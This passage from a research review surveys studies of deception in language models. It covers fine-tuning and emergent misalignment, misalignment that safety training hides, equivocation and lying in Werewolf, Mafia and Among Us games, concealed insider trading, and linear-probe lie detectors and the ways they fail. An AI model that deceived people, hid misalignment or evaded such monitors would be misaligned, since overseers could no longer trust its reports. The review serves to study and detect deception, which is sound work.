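Fine-tuning on data that includes a small share of misaligned examples can make a model more deceptive. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed misaligned examples into normal fine-tuning data and compared the resulting models with models fine-tuned on the normal data alone. With 2% misaligned examples, the deception rate of Qwen2.5-7B on a standard test rose from 18.9% to 22.8%, and with 20% it reached 26.3%. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear increase until misaligned examples made up 30% of the data, when its rate rose from 25.7% to 30.6%. The two models differed in both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which made Llama more resistant.

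In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All four became misaligned well beyond those subjects, including the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, that model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

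The effect of fine-tuning also depends on when it begins. Wen and colleagues gave the same training on insecure computer code to many saved versions of Olmo 3, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. Researchers who test only one base model could therefore easily mistake an effect of timing for an effect of the fine-tuning data.

Later training may hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned versions of GPT-4o did better on standard tests after training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but still gave misaligned answers when given a system prompt about coding. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts similar results from 2025 for misalignment linked to reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well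 in chats but not when it carried out tasks on its own. The misalignment disappeared after training on documents in the style of pretraining text that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. Training text about a behaviour can apparently affect how far that behaviour spreads once a reward has taught it, which neither the inheritance view nor the incentive view explains alone.

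### Base models and their assistants

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it keeps the pretraining text the same. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, did this for two sizes of Llama 3.1. One model tried to persuade another to view a house, adopt healthier habits, give to charity or accept a division of goods. Nothing in the prompt told it to deceive. The measure was how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs ended up:

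misalignment = (error at the end − error at the start) / number of turns by the speaker

Another model estimated what the listener believed, such as whether the house had a garage. Of the five measures that Abdulhai and colleagues tried, the one based on these estimates agreed best with people's ratings of deceptiveness.

| Task | 8B base | 8B assistant | 70B base | 70B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
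| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Dividing goods | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The assistants misled listeners more about the house but less about nutrition and charity. The raw measure is negative when a listener ends up better informed, but the published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves. The measure also counts honest mistakes that mislead the listener.

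Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that assistants deceive more when deception helps them succeed, as the incentive view predicts. The house-viewing results fit that conclusion, but the division-of-goods results don't, since the smaller assistant's score halved and the larger one's didn't change. Base models aren't trained to hold conversations, so the larger one may have scored only 0.20 in the house viewing because it was bad at selling. Either way, the same pretraining text led to quite different amounts of deception after post-training.

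Reinforcement learning can also reduce deception when the reward penalises it. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the house task, using their measure of misled beliefs as a penalty. The trained model scored 0.11 on that measure, against 0.49 for the standard assistant. A 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant that was only told to be truthful scored 0.75. The trained model was also somewhat less successful at the task (0.40 against 0.53), although results varied widely between conversations. Because training and testing used the same task and measure, the improvement might not extend to a model selling something else. *TruthRL* (2025) also used rewards to reduce false answers to factual questions, but those answers were errors, not lies.

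### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have added human lies to a pretraining corpus, or removed them, and then measured deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues call the link between training data and deception a research opportunity, but they did not test it.

A good experiment would need to compare training on lies with training on truthful text, as *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) shows. It continued training models on false text and trained control models on truthful text. The truthful Llama model answered all 12 of the main factual questions correctly, but it repeated the same passage in reply to all 768 prompts that required a decision. The model trained on falsehoods failed on 648 of them. Without the control, the researchers could have blamed the falsehoods for a failure that seems to come from training too many times on a small collection of documents.

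Reviews could supply four kinds of added text:

| | Review alone | Review followed by an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| **Dishonest review** | Unmarked lie | Lie that the investigation exposes |
| **Honest review** | Unmarked truth | Truth that the investigation confirms |

The same people should write the honest and dishonest reviews, on the same site and about the same kinds of product, with matching lengths and ratings. A fifth model would get more ordinary web text instead. If D is how often a model deceives, the two effects of interest are

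effect of unmarked lies = D(unmarked lies) − D(unmarked truths)

effect of exposed lies = D(exposed lies) − D(confirmed truths)

Finding enough lies would be the hardest part. Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of synthetic text in their shortest intervention. Matching that with 150-token reviews would take more than three million of them, and the best-known collection of fake hotel reviews has a few hundred. Other models could write the rest, but their lies might teach textbook cues instead of human habits, as Gemma's probably would. Online Mafia games are a better source for part of the corpus because they record who was lying, and a researcher could delete the ending to leave the lies unmarked. But the players have all agreed to the deception, so games couldn't entirely replace reviews or fraud.

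Adding lies to a corpus that already contains some tests the effect of having more. To test the effect of removing lies, a researcher could leave out whole sources, such as review sites and game forums, and replace them with similar text whose writers had no reason to lie. Some lies would remain, but the researcher wouldn't have to rely on a detector that can't recognise lies.

A full training run cost Tice and colleagues roughly $35,000, so testing five text mixes with three runs each would cost about $525,000. Starting from a shared model and adding the text late in training would cost far less and allow many more repeats. At least one comparison should still start from scratch, because early and late exposure had opposite effects after post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

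The researcher should test each model before and after post-training by having it write its own answers rather than choose from multiple-choice options. She would first check that the model knows the truth, then compare what it tells readers who can be misled with what it tells readers who already know the truth. Some tasks should resemble the added reviews, and others, such as reporting on failed software, should differ greatly from them. Separate tests of general ability and lying on request would show whether a model had become more willing to deceive or only better at it.

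If unmarked lies raised deception in the software reports, that would be the direct evidence the inheritance view lacks. If they had no effect but exposed lies did, the model would more likely be learning from accounts of what liars want and know. A last round of training could then reward half of the models for false claims of success that a grader believed. If those models all ended up lying equally often, regardless of their training text, the reward would have mattered more than the corpus. If the models trained on more lies learned to deceive faster, the corpus would have made deception easier for them to learn.

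## Whether human deception cues reveal a model's lies

To catch its model lying, a company could search the model's answers for the cues that psychologists look for in people. This would be inexpensive, and the company wouldn't need to know where the model learned to deceive. But the cues are weak even in human lies, and theories trace several of them to causes that a model may not have, such as guilt or a missing memory. A model could still show cues without those causes, since some come from strategies that would suit any liar and it might copy others from people.

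### Which causes a model shares

| Cause in people | Cue | Could a model show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Shorter, simpler accounts | Not for the human reason, though a reasoning model may write more before it answers |
| Fear or guilt | More negative emotion, less "I" | Probably only by copying |
| No memory of the event | Little sensory detail | Probably only by copying |
| Fear that someone will check | Few checkable details | Yes, as a strategy |
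| Wish to mislead without an outright falsehood | Vague or evasive answers | Yes, as a strategy or a habit from training |

A person who is inventing a story has less attention left for telling it well. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so lying doesn't leave it with less computation for the wording. However, reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and that working can be longer when they lie. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three such models 210 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter" who answers without regard for the truth. Truthful answers took fewer reasoning tokens than lies, by 10.3% for Gemma, 50.9% for GPT-OSS and 68.0% for Qwen. Gemma skipped its reasoning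 before 28.4% of its answers as a truth-teller, but only 5.8% as a liar.

The third role, a speaker who ignores the truth, makes it doubtful that lying itself caused the extra tokens. Morales and colleagues expected this role to need the fewest tokens, because such a speaker doesn't have to suppress the truth. Yet it took about as many as lying in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29.4% more than lying in Qwen. The models' reasoning suggests other causes. It sometimes dealt with what the role required or whether the prompt was testing safety rules, and lying also involved choosing among three wrong answers. A useful control would be an honest but awkward task, such as giving the letter after the correct one to a reader who knows the code. If that took as many tokens as lying, the count would reflect an unusual instruction.

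*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* reports a similar result in models that nobody told to lie, so unusual instructions can't explain it. The four reasoning models reasoned at greater length when they misrepresented their moves. But the extra reasoning may be a cause of the deception rather than a result, since it gives a model more chances to work out that a false message would benefit it. Neither experiment tested whether the token count can identify an individual lie, and a hard question would presumably lengthen an honest model's reasoning too.

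A lie can also take extra processing that doesn't lengthen the reply, so someone who sees only the reply would miss it. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about facts such as the capital of Australia, and looked at which words its internal layers favoured. Wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" already appeared at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. When the researchers disabled part of the processing at those tokens, the model often told the truth instead. They found no similar reliance on those tokens in truthful answers.

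Emotional cues are even harder to interpret in a model. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, in which 12 models played wolves hiding among villagers. Ordinary wolves used more words from an emotion dictionary than ordinary villagers did, but excluding the single word *tai* ("too") cut the difference from 0.139 to 0.002 matches per 100 tokens. One wolf used *tai* to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is a comment on the evidence rather than a sign of nerves. The wolves also referred to themselves more, whereas the distancing theory predicts that liars do so less. They used fewer aggressive words, although human liars on average use more anger words.

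Three human raters did score the wolves higher, by 0.19 points for emotional emphasis on a scale from 0 to 3 and by 0.42 points for excessive self-defence. But a wolf under suspicion has good reason to defend itself at length, whether or not it feels anything.

A lack of sensory detail, which can suggest that a person has no real memory of an event, is also unlikely to reveal a model's lies. An honest model reports on its work from the text in front of it, not from remembered sights and sounds, so its true reports wouldn't naturally contain more sensory detail than its lies. In a study by Pfründer and colleagues, Llama added sensory detail to both true and false accounts when it rewrote them.

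A lying model, like a lying person, could avoid details that someone might check. If a manager can read the system's logs, an agent that falsely claims to have tested a program has a reason not to name the test or say when it ran. Researchers could test for this by telling the agent in some trials that nobody keeps logs, then checking whether it gives more details. But a detailed answer wouldn't show that a model was honest, since models that are simply mistaken often invent exact dates and references.

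Vagueness is better documented. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and then discuss the deaths with the survivors. Another model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the players' deceptive statements as equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain lies but leaves vagueness as a low-risk alternative.

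They tested only one model, though, and equivocation dominated among crewmates as well as impostors. It was also more frequent in games with more ejections, but each ejection requires a meeting, so those games may contain more talk. Equivocation didn't make impostors more likely to win, which suggests it was more a habit than an effective strategy. The models in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, by contrast, lied outright about their party when silence would have counted as guilt. In Chinese Werewolf, wolves used more hedges than villagers but also more words of certainty. A detector based only on vagueness would therefore work only in some settings.

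### Two chatbots under questioning

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on surface cues from a detective game that ran for three days at an Italian science festival. The player questions two chatbots, both played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about an incident such as an insulting email from the festival's own account. After asking each up to four questions, the player shuts off the one that seems guilty. Players chose correctly in 56.6% of 415 completed games.

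Candussio and colleagues then compared the answers of the two roles:

| Average per answer | Truthful role | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

A classifier using these four features picked the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of games. Choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right in 60.8%.

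The classifier had an advantage over the players because it learned from hundreds of games with known answers, while a new player had only the conversation on the screen. Both had an easier task than a lie detector normally has, because exactly one of the two chatbots was deceptive. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, accuracy is Φ(d′/√2) for choosing between two speakers and Φ(d′/2) for judging one.

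The classifier's 75.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.98, or 69% accuracy if it had to judge one chatbot at a time. By the same conversion, the players' 56.6% corresponds to about 55%, almost the same as people's usual accuracy in judging human lies.

A more serious problem is how the researchers told the chatbots to behave. In the email case, they allowed the deceptive chatbot to lie if that helped it survive, but they also told it to "divert without giving a direct answer" if the player asked how it sent the email. They told the truthful chatbot to be transparent and to explain anything it left out. Asking a question in return is an easy way to divert a conversation, and question marks were the classifier's strongest predictor. A chatbot told to dodge questions would probably show the same markers even if it never wrote anything false. Candussio and colleagues also labelled every answer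 by the chatbot's role, so they counted the deceptive chatbot's true statements as deceptive.

The Werewolf games show that accuracy at predicting players' roles can be a very misleading measure of lie detection. Cui and colleagues used a simple classifier to separate the wolf side from ordinary villagers, with 88.1% accuracy. It was 89.8% accurate at separating ordinary villagers from honest players with special roles, such as the seer, who inspects one player each night. Seers, unlike ordinary villagers, have inspections to report, so a classifier can distinguish the two without detecting deception.

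RogueAI needs similar controls, such as an innocent chatbot instructed to deflect questions and a guilty one instructed to lie directly and at length. If the markers still separated guilty chatbots from innocent ones, they would be much better evidence of lying.

The result gives little support to the idea that human deception cues reveal a model's lies. The deceptive chatbot hedged about twice as often as the truthful one, while human liars on average use slightly fewer tentative words than truth-tellers. The deceptive chatbot's answers were shorter, as human lies tend to be, but length was the weakest of the four predictors.

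### Mafia players, human and artificial

If models inherited human liars' habits, a detector might find deceptive players about as easily in models' games as in people's. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o with 28 played by people. The researchers removed the roles from the transcripts and asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the two mafia players. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo correctly named at least one, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

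| Transcript | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Up to day 1 | 31.4% (35) | 46.4% (28) |
| Up to day 2 | 51.4% (35) | 57.1% (28) |
| Up to day 3 | 68.8% (32) | 73.9% (23) |
| Up to day 4 | 78.0% (9) | 62.5% (8) |
| Average | 52.3% (111) | 58.6% (87) |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people did, but the evidence for this is weak. Guessing was slightly easier in the human games because they had fewer players on average, and adjusting for this reduces the gap from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8. The 111 and 87 transcripts are also repeated extracts from the same 35 and 28 games. Even if they were independent, chance would often produce a gap of six points. On day 4, the detector did better on the models' games, though very few games lasted that long.

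The conversations also differed greatly in length. The models' messages averaged 110 words and the people's averaged 6. Over a whole game, that comes to about 29,500 words for the models and 430 for the people. Kao and colleagues doubt that this length overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days of play. But later days also include more votes and deaths, which could raise accuracy even if the long messages made the task harder.

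Using some of that information requires no skill at reading lies. The mafia kill only innocent players at night, so anyone can rule out the victims. In a ten-player game, random guesses that exclude the victims would find at least one mafia player about 46% of the time by day 3, compared with 38% for random guesses among all ten. The detector's explanations referred to votes and night kills as well as to what players wrote. We therefore can't conclude from its success that lying models show the same cues as lying people, or from its lower score on the models' games that models lie more skilfully than people.

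### Machine style and detectors trained on people

A model's ordinary writing differs from a person's in many ways besides its longer messages. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, measured 284 features of human text and text from 30 models. A classifier that used only these features to tell them apart reached an F1 of 0.83, averaged over human and machine text, and 0.81 on models and kinds of text it hadn't seen. The usefulness of many features depended on the model or type of text, but measures of vocabulary richness worked more generally.

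Vocabulary is also likely to mislead a lie detector based on human cues. The strongest cue in Hauch's table was that human liars use a less varied vocabulary. A detector that relied on this cue would react to a model's usual vocabulary whether or not the model was lying.

Suppose a detector gives human lies an average suspicion score 0.48 standard deviations higher than human truths. With its threshold halfway between the two averages, it flags about 60% of the lies and 40% of the truths. If a model's style lowered the score of everything it writes by one standard deviation, the detector would flag only 22% of the model's lies and 11% of its truths. The model's lies would still score higher than its truths by the same amount, but the detector would miss most of them because its threshold was set for human writing.

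Something like this may have happened in Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, which comes closest to testing a human-trained detector on lies written by a model. After Llama rewrote the statements, the detector caught only about 9% of the lies. Yet it would still rate a random rewritten truth as more truthful than a random rewritten lie 77% of the time, so a different threshold would have caught more lies.

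That 77% is less encouraging than it seems, because the researchers had selected statements that the detector originally separated perfectly. People had also invented the lies, and any remaining cues may have come from them, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector would handle lies that a model invented. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) has the same limitation, since it also used human lies that a model had rewritten.

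Papantoniou and colleagues trained detectors on human lies, and these detectors did poorly on reviews that Gemma generated. But Gemma made up its "truthful" reviews too, so the detectors may have missed its way of lying, or the two sets of reviews may not have differed in honesty.

No published study appears to have run the full comparison, in which people and a model both write lies and truths about facts that researchers can check, such as whether a program passed its tests. Researchers would train one detector on the people's statements and test it on the model's, then do the reverse. They would need to compare each author's lies with the same author's truths, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising machine style. Readers may find that style harder to spot. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), both people and models struggled to tell fake reviews written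 by models from real ones.

A company could compare a suspicious answer with the same model's honest answers to similar questions, which would remove most of the effect of machine style. The model should have the same role in each case, because changing the role can change the wording. Cui and colleagues gave six models the same public conversation but changed the role and speaking goal in the prompt, and the models used more words expressing certainty when they were assigned the role of a wolf.

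### What an alarm is worth

As in the earlier example of fake reviews, most alarms would be false if the model rarely lied. Suppose a detector is right about 75% of lies and 75% of truths, and the model lies in 1 statement out of 100. Among 10,000 statements, the detector would flag 75 of the 100 lies. It would also flag 2,475 of the 9,900 truths, so

share of alarms that are correct = 75 / (75 + 2,475) ≈ 2.9%

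Only one alarm in 34 would be correct. This problem doesn't show up in RogueAI because half of its chatbots are deceptive. For half of the alarms to be correct, a detector that still caught 75 lies could flag at most 75 truths, or about 0.76% of them. Under the bell-curve assumptions, that would require a d′ of about 3.1, which would give 94% accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths.

A weaker detector could still help with an audit. A reviewer who checked every alarm would read 2,550 statements instead of 10,000, and those would include three quarters of the lies. That might be worthwhile for an agent that handles large payments, but an alarm would be a poor reason to block an answer automatically.

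Several alarms about the same model are stronger evidence than one if the detector's mistakes are independent. Suppose that three statements are either all lies or all true, with the same 1% chance that they are lies. If all three set off the detector, the chance that they are lies rises to about 21%. But the mistakes probably won't be independent if the detector relies on style, because a model that hedges out of habit could set it off repeatedly while telling the truth.

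## Whether models represent human lies and their own lies alike

A model that hedges out of habit may still process a lie differently from an honest answer, and researchers can look for that difference in its activations. The activations may also help show where a model's lying comes from. Marks and colleagues expect a model's internal state when its assistant character lies to resemble its state when it processes text about human deception. If they are right, a detector built from the model's activations as it reads about human liars, or as it plays one, should also catch the model's own lies.

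### How a linear probe works

At each token, every layer of a model computes a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe applies logistic regression to this list, as the text detectors described earlier do to word counts:

p(lie | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·h))

Here w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further h extends in that direction, the higher the estimated probability of a lie. Researchers usually average over all the tokens of an answer.

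These studies mostly report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest statement. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. Below 0.5, honest statements tend to score higher than lies.

What a probe detects depends on how its two sets of training examples differ. The table shows how three kinds of probe should ideally classify two awkward cases. In the first, Mary makes a true but misleading remark about Valentino's mononucleosis. In the second, a model plays a flat-earther who sincerely denies that the Earth is round.

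| Probe for | Training examples compared | Mary's remark | The flat-earther's denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | True and false statements | No alarm | Alarm |
| A deceptive persona | Honest and deceptive characters | Alarm, if Mary resembles the deceptive characters | No alarm |
| Intent to deceive | One speaker with and without the aim to mislead | Alarm | No alarm |

### Training on a deceptive person

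One of the most widely used deception probes, introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, relies on role-play prompts. As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes, the prompt tells the model to "pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world", or an honest one. The researchers then supply the same reply after either prompt, such as a sentence about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They drop the last five tokens, so the probe uses only activations from before the sentence turns out true or false.

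Natarajan and colleagues say the probe captures intent, but the prompt changes the speaker's character as well as the intent. This makes the probe useful for testing the role view. If models learned lying as something human characters do, a model that hides an illegal trade should show some of the same activity, even though nobody has mentioned a deceptive person. To show that the role is specifically human, the researchers would also need a prompt about, say, a deceptive machine.

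On Gemma 2 9B, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets of the model's own answers. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the prompt instructs the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a dataset in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned. Probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations differed between lies and honest answers, but often not along the direction learned from the deceptive person.

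Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their scores, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. The kind of liar the model imitates evidently matters much more than what the liar talks about. With the best of 23 prompts for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797. Some of that gain is luck, because the researchers picked each prompt after seeing its test result.

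Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports how a probe trained on similar honest and deceptive instructions performs on five of these datasets with Llama 3.3 70B. The benchmark applies the probe at layer 20, and Al Zami and colleagues also trained one at layer 40, the middle of the model.

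| Kind of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed lies about facts | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hiding insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous subjects | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The high scores show that a pretended liar and a lying model have something in common. But the probe ranks insider-trading lies well at one layer and backwards at another, and does the opposite for denials of knowledge, which wouldn't happen if the model had a single stable representation of lying.

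A probe that ranks answers well may also be of little practical use. The benchmark sets the alarm threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers. At that threshold, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies in the last row, despite its AUROC of 0.94. The original probe's published result was at least 96% of lies caught with 1% false alarms, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that this figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected how the released code set the threshold.

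### Lies with and without an instruction

A probe trained on instructions to deceive may learn to recognize when a model is following an odd instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, which a user then asked about. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and another model judged whether it had deceived.

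A probe trained on the spontaneous lies reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect instructed lies. The noisier labels may also have kept the probe from relying on quirks of one setting.

The asymmetry arises partly because spontaneous lies are harder to classify than instructed ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and truths classified correctly, was 98.0% when a probe trained on spontaneous lies was tested on instructed ones, and 89.3% in the reverse direction. But a probe trained on spontaneous lies reached only 93.4% on new spontaneous lies, while one trained on instructed lies reached 100% on instructed lies. As a share of these ceilings, the transfer accuracies were 98.0%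 and 95.6%, so the gap shrinks from nearly nine points to about two.

The probe transferred poorly when it had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly classified 99.5% of the honest answers but only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

Luikham also compared directions. The cosine between two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

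which is 1 if they are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Between the instructed and spontaneous directions it was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against 0.011 by chance. Squaring these figures gives the share of one direction that lies along the other, about 27% and 19%.

Luikham steered a model in scenarios where it had fabricated an answer without being told to, pushing its activations away from the direction found in instructed fabrications. About 97% of the answers became honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The experiment used a small sample and only one model. Still, it is better evidence that the two kinds of fabrication share a mechanism than a probe that transfers between them, because the probe might only detect something that accompanies lying.

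### When the character believes the falsehood

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked what probes do when a model plays someone who is wrong but sincere. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half as a helpful assistant and half as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant normally maintains. By the definition used so far it isn't one, since the flat-earther believes it.

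Most probes seemed to work at first, but every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also tested three other possible confusions. In one test, the prompt contained examples that rewarded wrong answers, so a wrong answer was more probable than the right one. In another, a character privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the correct answer did not. The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B, and a high score means the probe separated true answers from false ones.

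| Probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Probability | Private belief | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
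| Truths, falsehoods and forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formatting test suggests that the "Did you lie?" probe, which scored 0.33, was responding to disobedience. The score could instead mean that the probe detected lying correctly. When the model plays a flat-earther, its character doesn't believe that "the Earth is round", so a probe for lying should rank that statement as the more suspicious answer. The private-belief test counts against this reading, because there the same probe tracked the truth rather than the character's belief.

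*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how a truth probe can score far below chance. If the probe's training examples all come from situations in which the model should answer truthfully, the true answer is always the required answer, and the examples can't show which of the two the probe is tracking. In a deceptive task with two possible answers, the true answer and the required one are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.17 for detecting truth is an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting the required answer. Such a low score therefore doesn't mean that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

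The last probe in the table, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, avoids the problem because some of its training prompts require wrong answers. Its perfect scores are partly a result of their choosing the training data with these confusions in mind. But its success with the characters shows that a model can play a sincere flat-earther and still represent which answer is true.

### One direction or many

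Transfer is difficult partly because lying seems to involve many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell models' deceptive arguments from honest ones with over 90% accuracy. They then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and retrained, counting between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model. Huan and colleagues could separate white lies from malicious ones, and omissions from outright falsehoods, within Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and found that none of the three worked best for every dataset and layer.

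A general direction may still exist. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about geography or fiction, worked well on other kinds. They mostly failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which Llama 3.3 70B dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, including the sycophantic lies. A probe trained on only one kind of lie can easily miss a direction that all the kinds share.

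Ying and colleagues also tested base models, which makes their work unusually relevant to what pretraining teaches. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. Post-training had apparently made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other lies. An assistant's lies may therefore resemble human ones less than its base model's would, even if it learned to lie from people.

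A shared direction also does not necessarily affect the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, it became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the shared direction made it slightly worse.

### Deceptive characters and hidden knowledge

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested the role view more directly. They had two small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They averaged each character's activations over its answers, which gives one vector v per character, and subtracted one group from the other:

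d = average v of deceptive characters − average v of honest characters

The two groups separated cleanly, and the default assistant fell near the honest characters. The direction d, found without any labelled lies, ranked lies in five other datasets better than chance. Probes that used only a few such character-based directions generally transferred better than ordinary probes.

Al Zami and colleagues repeated this with larger models and added ten characters who either deny knowledge or are candid about it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wider contrast averaged 0.90 on the five kinds of lie in the earlier table, compared with 0.78 for the layer-40 probe. But on Qwen 2.5 72B it averaged 0.44, which is worse than guessing, and getting Qwen to stay in character more often didn't solve the problem.

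Even the success on Llama is doubtful evidence that the model represents its own lies as those of a deceptive character. When the researchers excluded denials of knowledge, the best direction came from comparing flatterers and yes-men with critics and sceptics, none of whom were meant to be deceptive. The directions may instead capture an eagerness to please, or a smooth manner that spin doctors and flatterers share.

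The denials of knowledge allow a stricter test, because a lie and an honest answer can be the same sentence. Llama replied "I do not know the answer" to 78 hazardous questions that it could answer and to 112 that it couldn't. The three main character contrasts scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on these answers, while directions chosen at random reached 0.73. The contrasts seemed to respond mostly to the words of a denial.

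Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a second kind of direction, based on whether the model knows the answer. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after each question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. This direction scored 0.79 on Llama's identical denials and 0.84 on Mistral's, both above the random range. It was barely above that range on Qwen and failed on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect what the questions were about.

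A knowledge direction could address a weakness of the role view. If a model concealed a fact by switching to a character who doesn't know it, as in Marks and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob, the direction might still show that the model has the information.

None of these directions is ready to be used as a lie detector. With false alarms held to 1% of honest answers, the wider contrast caught 47% of Llama's lies on average. If 1 statement in 100 were a lie, as in the earlier example, about a third of the statements it flagged would be lies.

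### Misleading truths

In principle, a probe for falsehood should miss remarks like Mary's. Berger (2026) tested this in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* by training truth probes on more than 6,000 true and false statements, then running them on answers to 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. One version of each probe used bare statements, and the other used statements that answered a question in a dialogue. The table shows how many answers of each kind the probes flagged.

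| Model and format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, bare | 84% | 54% | 23% |
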